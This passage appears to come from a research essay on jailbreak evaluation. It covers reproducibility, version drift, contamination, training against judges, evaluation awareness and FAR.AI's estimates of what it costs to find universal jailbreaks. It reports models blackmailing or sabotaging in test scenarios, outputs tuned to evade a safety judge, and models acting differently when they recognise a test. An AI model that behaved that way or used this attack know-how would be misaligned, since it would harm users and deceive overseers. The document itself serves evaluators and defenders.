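To make runs repeatable, the toolbox saves the model, dataset and attack settings in one file, along with every response, the judge's scores, and the time and computing used. It also saves the exact tokens the model received at each step, including the system prompt and template, so another team can spot a formatting error or an automatically inserted date. The toolbox focuses on open-weight models and does not yet directly support defences outside the model.

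### Rebuilding attacks from papers

The 30 attacks rebuilt in *Jailbreak Foundry* show how closely a second team can reproduce published results. AI agents rebuilt 22 of them with the original code and 8 from the papers alone, then ran each under settings matched to its paper. The new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Eighteen were within 5 points of the published rate, but six differed by more than 10, and the differences ranged from 16 points below to 20 above.

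The average looks better than it should because the agents got an extra round of repairs only when a result was more than 10 points too low, and they did not re-examine results that were too high. The attack that beat its published rate by 20 points used stronger retries than the original, so it was partly a different attack.

The paper reports that attacks rebuilt with code scored an average of 2 points above their published rates, while those rebuilt without it scored 4.5 points below. The researchers also rebuilt five attacks both ways. The average success rate was 66.5% when they worked from the original papers alone and 86.3% when they had the code, compared with the published average of 77.0%. One attack gained 48.6 points from the code and another about 5. The researchers chose some of the five because the rebuilt versions' results had differed most from the published ones, so the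 benefit for a typical attack is probably smaller.

The code helped mainly because it contained defaults, retry rules and formatting that the papers left out. A team without the code may guess these details wrong. Maple and colleagues also failed to match some published rates when they prepared attacks for MLCommons.

### One name, several models

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, ran a test much like the detective chatbot's. They gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. The November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key 4.63% of the time, and the January 2024 version 16.11% of the time. If a paper names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", readers can't tell which version was tested. Evertz and colleagues also examined 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and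 security, and found that 53 did not identify their models precisely enough. None of the 53 discussed the problem.

Copies of an open-weight model vary too, because distributors often quantize the weights, storing them with fewer bits to save memory. Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on copies of CodeLlama 7B from two distributors.

| Source of the model | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
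|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |

Lower precision can't explain the whole pattern, since Ollama's 8-bit copy was no easier to attack than the original. TheBloke's quantized copies may have run with a different chat template, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

Lowering precision can also make one model refuse more often and another less often. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports tests of three small models on harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B refused 5.7 percentage points more of them than at 16 bits, while Qwen3-4B refused 8.6 points fewer. A tester therefore can't correct for precision by adjusting every model's refusal rate by the same amount.

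Anyone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company may not know which version they are getting. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 hosted versions of four Llama models with the weights Meta had released and found that eleven gave a detectably different mix of responses. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), by Li, He and colleagues, who work for a company that routes requests between hosts, reports that hosts also differ in how much text they accept and how they report errors. A long attack prompt might therefore work at one host and exceed the length limit at another, and a poorly written script could count the resulting error as a refusal.

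#### Changes without notice

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests the host has changed the model, the software or the hardware. They found 37 suspected changes, including 34 in open-weight models and none in the 19 models they followed at OpenAI. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply.

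This method costs about 14 cents a year per model, but it can't show whether a change affected refusals. It would also miss a new filter that stops harmful requests before they reach the model, because the filter would let the letter "x" through.

Claude's responses changed under the same model names in 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered their quality in August and early September. According to a company notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its effect grew from 29 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that running one service on three hardware platforms is difficult.

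The bugs affected quality in general, and Anthropic's account does not show that they changed refusals. But the company could not at first tell the problems users reported from normal variation, so an outside tester who sent a hundred requests that August would have had little chance of noticing the bugs.

### Retired models

Companies eventually withdraw old model versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 23 October 2026 or earlier for eight of the ten OpenAI versions that Evertz and colleagues tested, including both versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI may sell some developers continued access, but most researchers cannot repeat the comparison less than a year after its publication.

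A provider can also shut down the model that a study used to judge whether attacks succeeded. GPT-4 was the target, the judge or both in 14 of *Jailbreak Foundry*'s 30 re-runs, and it is on the same shutdown list. Researchers can still run an open-weight judge, such as the one JailbreakBench used.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical paper abstracts. In 42% of these mentions, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. The study lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that CAISI staff hijacked 81% of the time, as retired in October 2025, nine months after CAISI published that result.

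Models can disappear within months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports an August 2026 audit of a study with measurements from May and June. Ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available from their host. In software engineering, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* found that only five of 69 studies were fit to try reproducing, and none of the five reproduced completely. The causes included retired models, missing scripts and poor instructions.

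Running the attack on the company's recommended replacement is a new test. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, the same 30 attacks succeeded an average of 78.8% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. But the rates for individual attacks on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%, so an attack's rate on the old model can't be used to work out its rate on the new one. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-tested 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, also found lower success rates on newer models.

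### Frozen models and deployed systems

Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can test the same weights ten years later. But the copy lacks the filters and system prompt that a company may add, so the result may not apply to the product people use. Researchers can add public filters, as *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) does with Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, but they can't copy a company's private ones. Hosted filters also change. OpenAI shut down an earlier moderation model in October 2025 and told developers to use its successor.

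Tests of commercial systems are more useful to the public because they cover the filters as well as the model, but outsiders cannot preserve those systems. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, but its *Model deprecations* page says that requests to retired models fail. The company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retiring models limits research.

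Anthropic could let authorised reviewers repeat old tests on the stored weights. Reviewers could reproduce a test of the whole product only if Anthropic had also kept the filters, system prompt and serving software used in the original test.

A tester can get some of the benefits of both kinds of model by running every attack on a commercial system and a frozen open-weight model. Suppose an attack works on 60% of requests to the commercial system and 40% of those to the frozen model. A year later, another laboratory gets 20% and 40%. Its code evidently still works on the frozen model, so the commercial system has probably changed. If the laboratory gets 20% and 10% instead, it should check its own code first.

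### What records can recover

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend reporting exact version names and archiving the weights of open models. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-3.5's performance on materials science varied by 19% over 18 months, and it recommends reporting the date of each evaluation.

| Record | What others can do with it | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
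| Exact version name | Test the same version while the company offers it | A retired version |
| Host, date and time | Check the test against known incidents and updates | Changes that nobody disclosed |
| Weights, precision and distributor | Run the same copy of an open-weight model | A company's private filters |
| Full input, including the chat template | Find formatting errors | Text that a hosted service adds out of sight |
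| Responses | Apply another judge or definition of success | Responses to further attempts or new prompts |

Reviewers can still re-score stored responses when a model is no longer available, but they can't learn whether an attack that failed ten times would have worked on the eleventh try, or whether a later safety patch would have stopped an attack that worked. The responses alone also don't prove which model wrote them.

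An evaluator can publish all of these records except the full inputs and the responses, which would reveal attack prompts and harmful content.

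## Does publishing a test spoil it?

Publishing the records a second laboratory needs to repeat a test also lets developers prepare for it. A published test can lose value in four ways. Its prompts can enter training data by accident, developers can train on them deliberately, developers can tune a system to score well with a known judge, and a model can recognise the test and behave better than usual. Any of these can raise a score more than it improves safety, and keeping the prompts private prevents only some of them.

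### Prompts that enter training data by accident

Developers train language models on web text, which includes public benchmarks and papers about them. Most research on this problem, called contamination, concerns exam-style tests, where a model trained on the answers can repeat them. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training a fairly small model on reworded test questions raised its score to GPT-4's level.

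The right response to nearly every attack prompt in a jailbreak test is a refusal, so the test has no answer key to leak. Accidentally training a model on the prompts could therefore raise or lower its score. The model may learn to refuse the prompts if its training data describes them as attacks, or to comply if the data pairs them with harmful answers, which JailbreakBench publishes.

The safety studies closest to this question compare results on public prompts with results on new or reworded ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models, which are classifiers that flag harmful text, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones written for the study. All ten did worse on the new prompts, and the top scorer, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

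Part of the difference comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that lets nearly everything through does better on the public set. The last two columns below give scores on harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's totals. These scores are ranges because the study does not report how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each guard got right.

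| Guard model | Public, all | New, all | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The gap nearly disappears for the last two guards but remains at roughly 40 to 60 points for the first two. Something other than contamination may explain the remaining gap. The public prompts tend to be openly harmful, while the new ones use professional pretexts, and at least one published example of the new prompts reads like an ordinary security question. Young accepts that the study does not prove contamination.

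In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that rewording public requests while keeping their intent raised the average attack success rate on ten models from 3.86% to 87.54% for AdvBench and from 10.55% to 79.10% for HarmBench. But rewording is a kind of attack, and a model that had never seen either dataset might show the same gap. So the finding is stronger evidence that results on the original wording are a poor guide to safety than that models have memorised that wording. Also, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are near-copies of others, so a model that learns to refuse a few of them will probably refuse many.

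### Deliberate training on the test

The best experiment on deliberate training comes from Anthropic, a model developer. One of its tests puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The model's initial training predated the test's publication, so accidental exposure could not have affected the result.

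Training on test-like scenarios lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of other situations, so publishing only the 1% score, though accurate, would have given a misleading picture of the model.

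Kutasov and colleagues had more success when they trained the model on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The model matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it did better on the broader audit too.

The test-like scenarios imitated the test's prompts without copying them. A developer could write similar imitations from a published practice set, or even from a detailed description of a test. If the evaluator used a private set in the same style, the score on that set would also improve, so keeping the exact wording secret would not reveal the problem.

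### Tuning to a known judge

Developers who know which judge a test uses can install it as a filter, which is the crudest way to exploit it and one reason MLCommons keeps its own judge secret. They can also use the judge's verdicts as a reward in training, and the model may then learn to produce harmful responses that the judge misses.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied this with Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. On one set of human-labelled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. They then trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, giving more reward for responses that Jev rated less likely to be harmful. Each run lasted 300 steps and produced 76,800 responses. A separate judge also scored these responses, but its scores did not affect the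 reward.

The rate of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell in all eleven runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. But in most of these runs, those responses made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training removed the harm Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed. When the reward was a simple pass or fail, the rate of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose in both runs.

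Suppose the detective chatbot leaks a secret in 200 of 1,000 responses, 180 outright and 20 through hints that the judge misses. After training against the judge, it leaks 10 outright and 15 through hints that the judge misses. The measured rate falls from 18% to 1%, and the true rate from 20% to 2.5%. The chatbot is much safer, but the judge now misses 60% of leaks instead of 10%. An evaluator who corrected the new score with the judge's old error rates would still underestimate the leaks by more than half.

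The improvement in Lee and colleagues' experiment was also real. With an extra reward for helpfulness, the success rate for Llama on HarmBench, which has its own judge, fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. Checking with another judge is sensible but may not catch everything. Two public guard models each missed about half of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had missed. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, one of them would have missed only about three. In a later set of ten misses confirmed by people, no language model judge caught more than one.

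Public judges can also react to superficial wording. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested nine guard models and found that small additions to a harmful response could change the verdict to harmless. In one test, this worked on 38% of harmful responses for the most vulnerable guard and on less than 6% for two guards trained on more varied safe responses. A model trained against a vulnerable guard could learn to use such wording without its developer intending it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also warns that a model's response style can make it look more robust than it is.

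A similar problem has appeared outside safety testing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that an automated optimiser learned which terms an LLM judge favoured and began adding them to every explanation.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that a scenario looks artificial or resembles published tests, and behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. Recognising the test spoils a safety score only if it changes the model's behaviour.

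*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studies the two steps separately in eight experiments on 37 open models. It also examines whether apparent recognition is only a reaction to the prompt's format. It argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless evaluators specify which kind of awareness they measured.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably leading models can tell transcripts of safety tests from transcripts of real use, and how recognisable each test is. The software works with any test in an Inspect-compatible format, so evaluators can check their own tests before publishing them. If a test is easy to recognise, evaluators still need a separate experiment to establish whether recognition changes the models' answers.

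The claim that publishing a test helps models recognise it rests mainly on argument. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that training a model on scenarios resembling a test might make it better at spotting tests. This is plausible, and it would mean that deliberate training can spoil a test in two ways, by teaching the model the expected behaviour and by teaching it when to show that behaviour. Keeping a test private would not fully prevent recognition, because a private test can also look artificial.

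Researchers could check directly whether publishing a test spoils it by training one copy of an open model on published descriptions of the test and another on unrelated text of the same length. They would then give both copies the same requests, once in the style of the test and once as ordinary users would write them. If publication had spoiled the test, the first copy would behave better than the second only on the test-style requests.

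### What BenchRisk's longevity scores measure

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to rate how well benchmarks resist this kind of decay. Their system, BenchRisk, covers 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, along with 196 precautions. One of its five scores rates longevity from 0 to 100.

Experts estimate how severe each problem would be and how much each precaution would reduce its severity or likelihood. For example, they rate the severity of unlimited test runs by developers at 0.8 and initially treat the problem as certain. They estimate that AILuminate's restrictions on test runs reduce the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points for the reduction. BenchRisk adds up these points and rescales the total.

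| Benchmark | What it tests | Longevity score |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | General safety | 75 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | Abstract reasoning | 52 |
| MLCommons safety benchmark v0.5 | General safety | 21 |
| ToxiGen | Hate speech | 10 |
| ARC-AGI, public version | Abstract reasoning | 9 |
| AIRBench | Risks named in regulations and policies | 4 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | Repetition of common falsehoods | 0 |

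The scores measure precautions, not how long a benchmark stayed useful. Because many of the precautions involve secrecy, public benchmarks almost inevitably score badly. McGregor and colleagues compared the scores with how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, but they say the sample is far too small to draw conclusions. The 26 benchmarks do not include HarmBench or JailbreakBench.

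There is also a conflict of interest, because AILuminate and BenchRisk have an author in common and BenchRisk's first list of problems came from work on AILuminate and its predecessor. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour early benchmarks, although BBQ also shares an author with BenchRisk and still scored 0. When five of them separately assessed BBQ's 196 precautions, they all agreed on 117, which they describe as moderate agreement. Longevity scores are useful as a checklist, but a difference of a few points means little.

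Entrants can overfit to a private test without seeing its questions, because each score reveals a little about them. ARC-AGI's private version was used for about 10,000 evaluations over four years of competitions, and its creators think entrants have now overfitted to it.

### What the remedies cost

A held-out test set, like the confidential half of *AILuminate*, protects best against memorised prompts. Each half has 12,000 prompts, so even a small gap between a system's practice and official scores is informative. If the system gave unsafe responses to about 10% of prompts, a gap of one percentage point would be larger than chance would usually produce, provided that the prompts were independent.

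Scores stay comparable over time as long as the private set does not change. Replacing leaked prompts with reserve prompts may change the test's difficulty, and a private set from another source may measure something else. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which concerns general capability tests, moving from fully public to fully private benchmarks reduced the gap between scores and user satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three, because the public and private versions weighted the tested skills differently.

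Keeping test items secret prevents only one of the five kinds of contamination that Angulo and colleagues describe, the direct kind, in which the items themselves enter the training data. A model may still have been trained on the sources that evaluators used to build the items, or have learned the items' general pattern. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark has this weakness because its private prompts use publicly known attacks. An AI agent with internet access may also find the answers during the test.

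Marker strings take much less work. An evaluator puts the same long random string in every test file, and before training, developers remove any document that contains it. The prompts don't change, so scores remain comparable. But the string doesn't help if people copy the prompts without it, and a developer who wants to train on the test can ignore it. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen a marked file, but failing to reproduce it does not prove that the prompts were absent from the training data.

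#### Regenerated prompts

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the test easy to replace. Its system, JBDistill, applies existing attacks to 200 HarmBench requests, using four small open models to develop the prompts. It then selects the prompts that work on the most of these models. Evaluators can produce a new version of the test by rerunning the process with different models, attacks or random choices.

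The most aggressive selection rule produced single prompts that succeeded, on average, 81.8% of the time against ten models that were not used to build the test, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's own prompts. But choosing prompts that work on almost every model makes it harder to tell models apart. With that rule, 32 of the 45 pairs of models had margins of error that did not overlap. A rule that spread the prompts more evenly over the requests had a lower success rate, 73.3%, but 38 pairs had margins that did not overlap.

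Each new version of a test also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Suppose the attack success rate for an unchanged open-weight model is 50% on the old version and 65% on the new one. A new chatbot with a rate of 55% on the new version is probably safer than one with a rate of 50% on the old version. Subtracting 15 points from every new score would be too crude a correction, because the new prompts may be much harder for some models than for others. Evaluators should run several unchanged models on both versions and publish all the results. They also need to keep the old prompts so that others can repeat the comparison later.

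#### Gated and versioned datasets

Evaluators can also gate a dataset, requiring people to identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading it. Automated web crawlers generally can't complete that step, so gating helps prevent accidental training on the test. It does less to prevent deliberate training, because an approved user can ignore the conditions or pass on a copy. Gating alone doesn't make results harder to compare, since approved users all receive the same prompts.

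Version numbers help readers see which scores they can compare, though they don't prevent leaks. For example, SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, has 44 risk categories, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). Suppose each category counted equally and a model always complied in ten of them and always refused in the rest. If a new version dropped one of those ten, the model's compliance rate would fall from 22.7% to 20.9% with no change in its behaviour.

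### When training on a public test is desirable

Supporters of open tests can reply that developers ought to train on known attacks, since people use those attacks in real life. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak. They object to it when the test is a proxy for a broader failure, because training may remove the symptom and leave the cause.

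For a jailbreak test, it matters how far a model's resistance extends beyond the published prompts. Suppose the detective chatbot's developer trains it on published role-play attacks. The invented success rates below show three possible results.

| Tested after training | Before training | Memorised the prompts | Learned to distrust role-play | Learned to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
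| The same prompts, reworded | 50% | 45% | 8% | 6% |
| New role-play attacks on other novels | 50% | 48% | 10% | 8% |
| Attacks of a different kind | 50% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Harmless role-play that the chatbot refuses | 2% | 2% | 40% | 3% |

The published prompts cannot distinguish these cases. Testers can detect simple memorisation by rewording the prompts, and can try new kinds of attack to see whether the chatbot has learned anything broader. The last row matters because a chatbot that refuses all role-play would be safer against these attacks but useless to many readers. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) applies a related method to harmless requests, testing whether small wording changes that preserve the meaning turn an acceptance into a refusal.

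The "before" column is just as important because Young's new prompts and Golchin and Wetter's reworded ones may have been harder from the start, so a low score on them does not by itself prove memorisation. Researchers could avoid this problem by training on a random half of a set of prompts and keeping the other half for testing. They would also need a comparison model with the same amount of general safety training, in case any extra training would have helped equally.

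Only the company that owns a closed model can run this experiment on it, but outsiders can run it on open-weight models. If the trained model improved no more on the unseen half than the comparison model did, it would have memorised the prompts. If it improved more, and also resisted new kinds of attack without refusing more harmless requests, publishing the test would have made the model safer, though the published prompts could no longer measure by how much.

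## Does publishing help attackers?

Attackers can read a published test as easily as developers can. How much they gain depends on what they could already do and on whether developers can fix a weakness before many people exploit it.

### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of the types it describes match parts of a jailbreak test. The text of a working attack prompt is a data hazard, because the danger lies in the specifics. The general idea behind an attack can be an idea hazard even without the text, since someone who learns only that role-play defeats the detective chatbot may be able to write a working prompt.

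Bostrom's third type of information hazard is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to information that is already known increases risk. It weakens the common defence that material is already public. Attackers have far more options than they can try, so a publication that points out the most promising ones, such as a ranking of public attacks by success rate, saves them time even if it contains no new attacks.

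Hiding information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Similarly, an evaluator who announces that one attack is too dangerous to name tells attackers that an attack worth finding exists.

Bostrom listed these hazards but did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness. The list helps an evaluator see what could go wrong with a release, but it does not help them decide whether to go ahead.

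### When publication helps defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to make that comparison. They wrote it after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, when both sides of the debate were borrowing arguments from software security.

How much attackers gain from publication depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders may also have the knowledge already or be unable to use it. Their gain also depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can reach every affected system.

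For example, in 2003 a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system, so many owners learned of a danger they could not cheaply remove.

These factors give different answers for four things that an evaluator might publish.

| Published item | What attackers gain | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
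| Category name, such as role-play | Little, since the idea is well known and they still have to write a prompt | A mechanism to test and guard against |
| Working attack prompt | Something they can use at once, without skill, until a developer blocks it | An exact case to reproduce and fix |
| Automated attack tool | A supply of new prompts, including replacements for blocked ones | Large-scale testing and examples for training |
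| One model's weakness | Which product to choose and what to try first | A reason for the company to act and for customers to be careful |

The tool is the most sensitive of the four because it remains useful after a developer blocks any single prompt. Shevlane and Dafoe note that code helps less capable people most, since more capable people can rebuild it from the paper. *Jailbreak Foundry* automates the rebuilding of published attacks, which suggests that the gap between the two groups is shrinking.

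Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, or that earlier papers already contain most of it. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This counts against JailbreakBench's argument that the code for most attacks was already public. But their reasoning is less convincing for an attack that has circulated for years, because researchers can't take it out of circulation by leaving it out of a new paper.

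They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they mainly discuss AI used to deceive people, such as a case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. No company can remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, whereas a developer may be able to correct the weakness in its product that a jailbreak exploits. Their conclusion therefore applies less well to jailbreaks than the factors they considered.

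### Hosted models and released weights

A company that hosts its own model can change the model or its filters for every customer at once. After catching an attacker who was experimenting with AI in a hacking campaign, Google strengthened its classifiers and the model.

The developer of an open-weight model can fix a vulnerability only in the next version, and may not fix it even then. FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attacks on the new model succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

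Open-weight models are also easier to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies put the difference at about 15 times. Within six months, the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours, which Davies credited to engineering effort. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, describes a wider gap in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Gleave says that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-defended hosted models, but that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight one.

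A published prompt for an open-weight model saves an expert a few hours at most, but it keeps working as long as people have the weights. Experts can retrain such a model to stop refusing, so the prompt mostly helps people who lack that skill. For a well-defended hosted model, a published prompt could save an expert weeks of work, but only until the company blocks it.

### What it cost FAR.AI to find jailbreaks

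*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break four leading hosted models. The FAR.AI team assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, with a few of its own. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, and the others strengthen it, disguise it or follow it up. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

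The team tested 1,500 combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500. The team did not test attacks that adapt to the model's refusals, because such attacks cost much more to run.

The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 in each domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and then on 24 others, and dropped it from a domain if it succeeded on fewer than half at either stage.

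| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and exclude the work of building it. Timm and colleagues accept that for anyone else the figures indicate only which models are harder to break.

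The amounts also depend on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, while a table in the full report puts it at $206. The lower figure is apparently the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher figure is the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, and it allows for near-duplicates. Grok is the cheapest to break by either calculation.

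The $14,000 figure is a lower limit on an attacker's average cost. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work, so an attacker would need at least 330 tries on average. A lucky attacker could spend much less, since at a rate of 3 in 1,000 about a quarter of attackers would succeed within 100 tries. The report gives the same limit for biology on Grok and Gemini, where the team also found no universal jailbreaks, even though its formula includes each model's price per attempt. The limit therefore seems to depend more on how many combinations the team tested than on how well a particular model resists attack.

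Someone who wants the answer to a single question doesn't need a universal jailbreak either. A prompt that works only on that question would be enough, and the search was not designed to find such prompts.

#### How the judge affects the result

GPT-5.4-mini scored each response on whether it complied, whether it was relevant and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. To check these scores, team members labelled 600 responses. The model's judgments matched theirs on 89.0%. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks.

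The judge raised so few false alarms that most of the jailbreaks found on Grok and Gemini are probably real. Its misses matter more where the team found no jailbreaks. In biology, the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold.

The judge's misses can't be spread that evenly, however. It missed 27% of real jailbreaks in explosives, so if the misses were evenly spread, even a perfect attack would have a measured success rate of only 73%. Yet the team found universal jailbreaks there on both models, which may be because the strongest attacks produce answers that are easier to judge. Even so, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

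The results for Anthropic and OpenAI are more reliable. The labellers found no real jailbreaks among 200 randomly chosen responses from two earlier models from those companies, so the judge was not missing many. But nobody checked whether Grok's and Gemini's answers were accurate enough to help an attacker.

All four models now have successors. In November, Gray Swan reported that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from Gemini 4 Neon had a 6.2% chance of success. FAR.AI used a different measure, so this result does not show whether Google has fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI found.

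### Why a category can outlast a prompt

Timm and colleagues adapted public prompts instead of copying them because they expected that companies had blocked the exact wording of widely shared attacks, but that the underlying mechanisms would still work in a new form. If they are right, a category stays useful to attackers for longer than a prompt does, so evaluators who publish categories and withhold prompts are releasing the more durable of the two. Exact prompts can also last when the developer does nothing, as with DeepSeek's unpatched jailbreak.

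An attack idea that stays effective over time may still be hard to use. Someone who knows only that role-play can work has to write a scene that succeeds against a particular model, and Gleave says that almost no technique works alone.

FAR.AI's two searches give a rough measure of how much a tester's skill adds. Both covered the same 23 core strategies about evenly, so the tester's advantage came mainly from choosing what to combine with them. Those choices raised the share of successful combinations from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini. A list of the core strategies would not have given an attacker that advantage, but a ranking of the best additions might have.

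The skill is within most people's reach, though. Gleave compares many of the most effective techniques to deceiving a gullible person, which takes no technical training. FAR.AI says that someone using Google can find the components of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok without anyone choosing the combinations. An automated tool can therefore replace skill, which is a stronger reason to withhold tools than to withhold category names.

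FAR.AI's own disclosure mostly follows this reasoning. The public report describes types of technique and includes shortened examples of harmful responses, but it leaves out operational details, and its chart of the most effective techniques identifies them by number, not name. AI companies received the full version before publication. Governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can apply for it.

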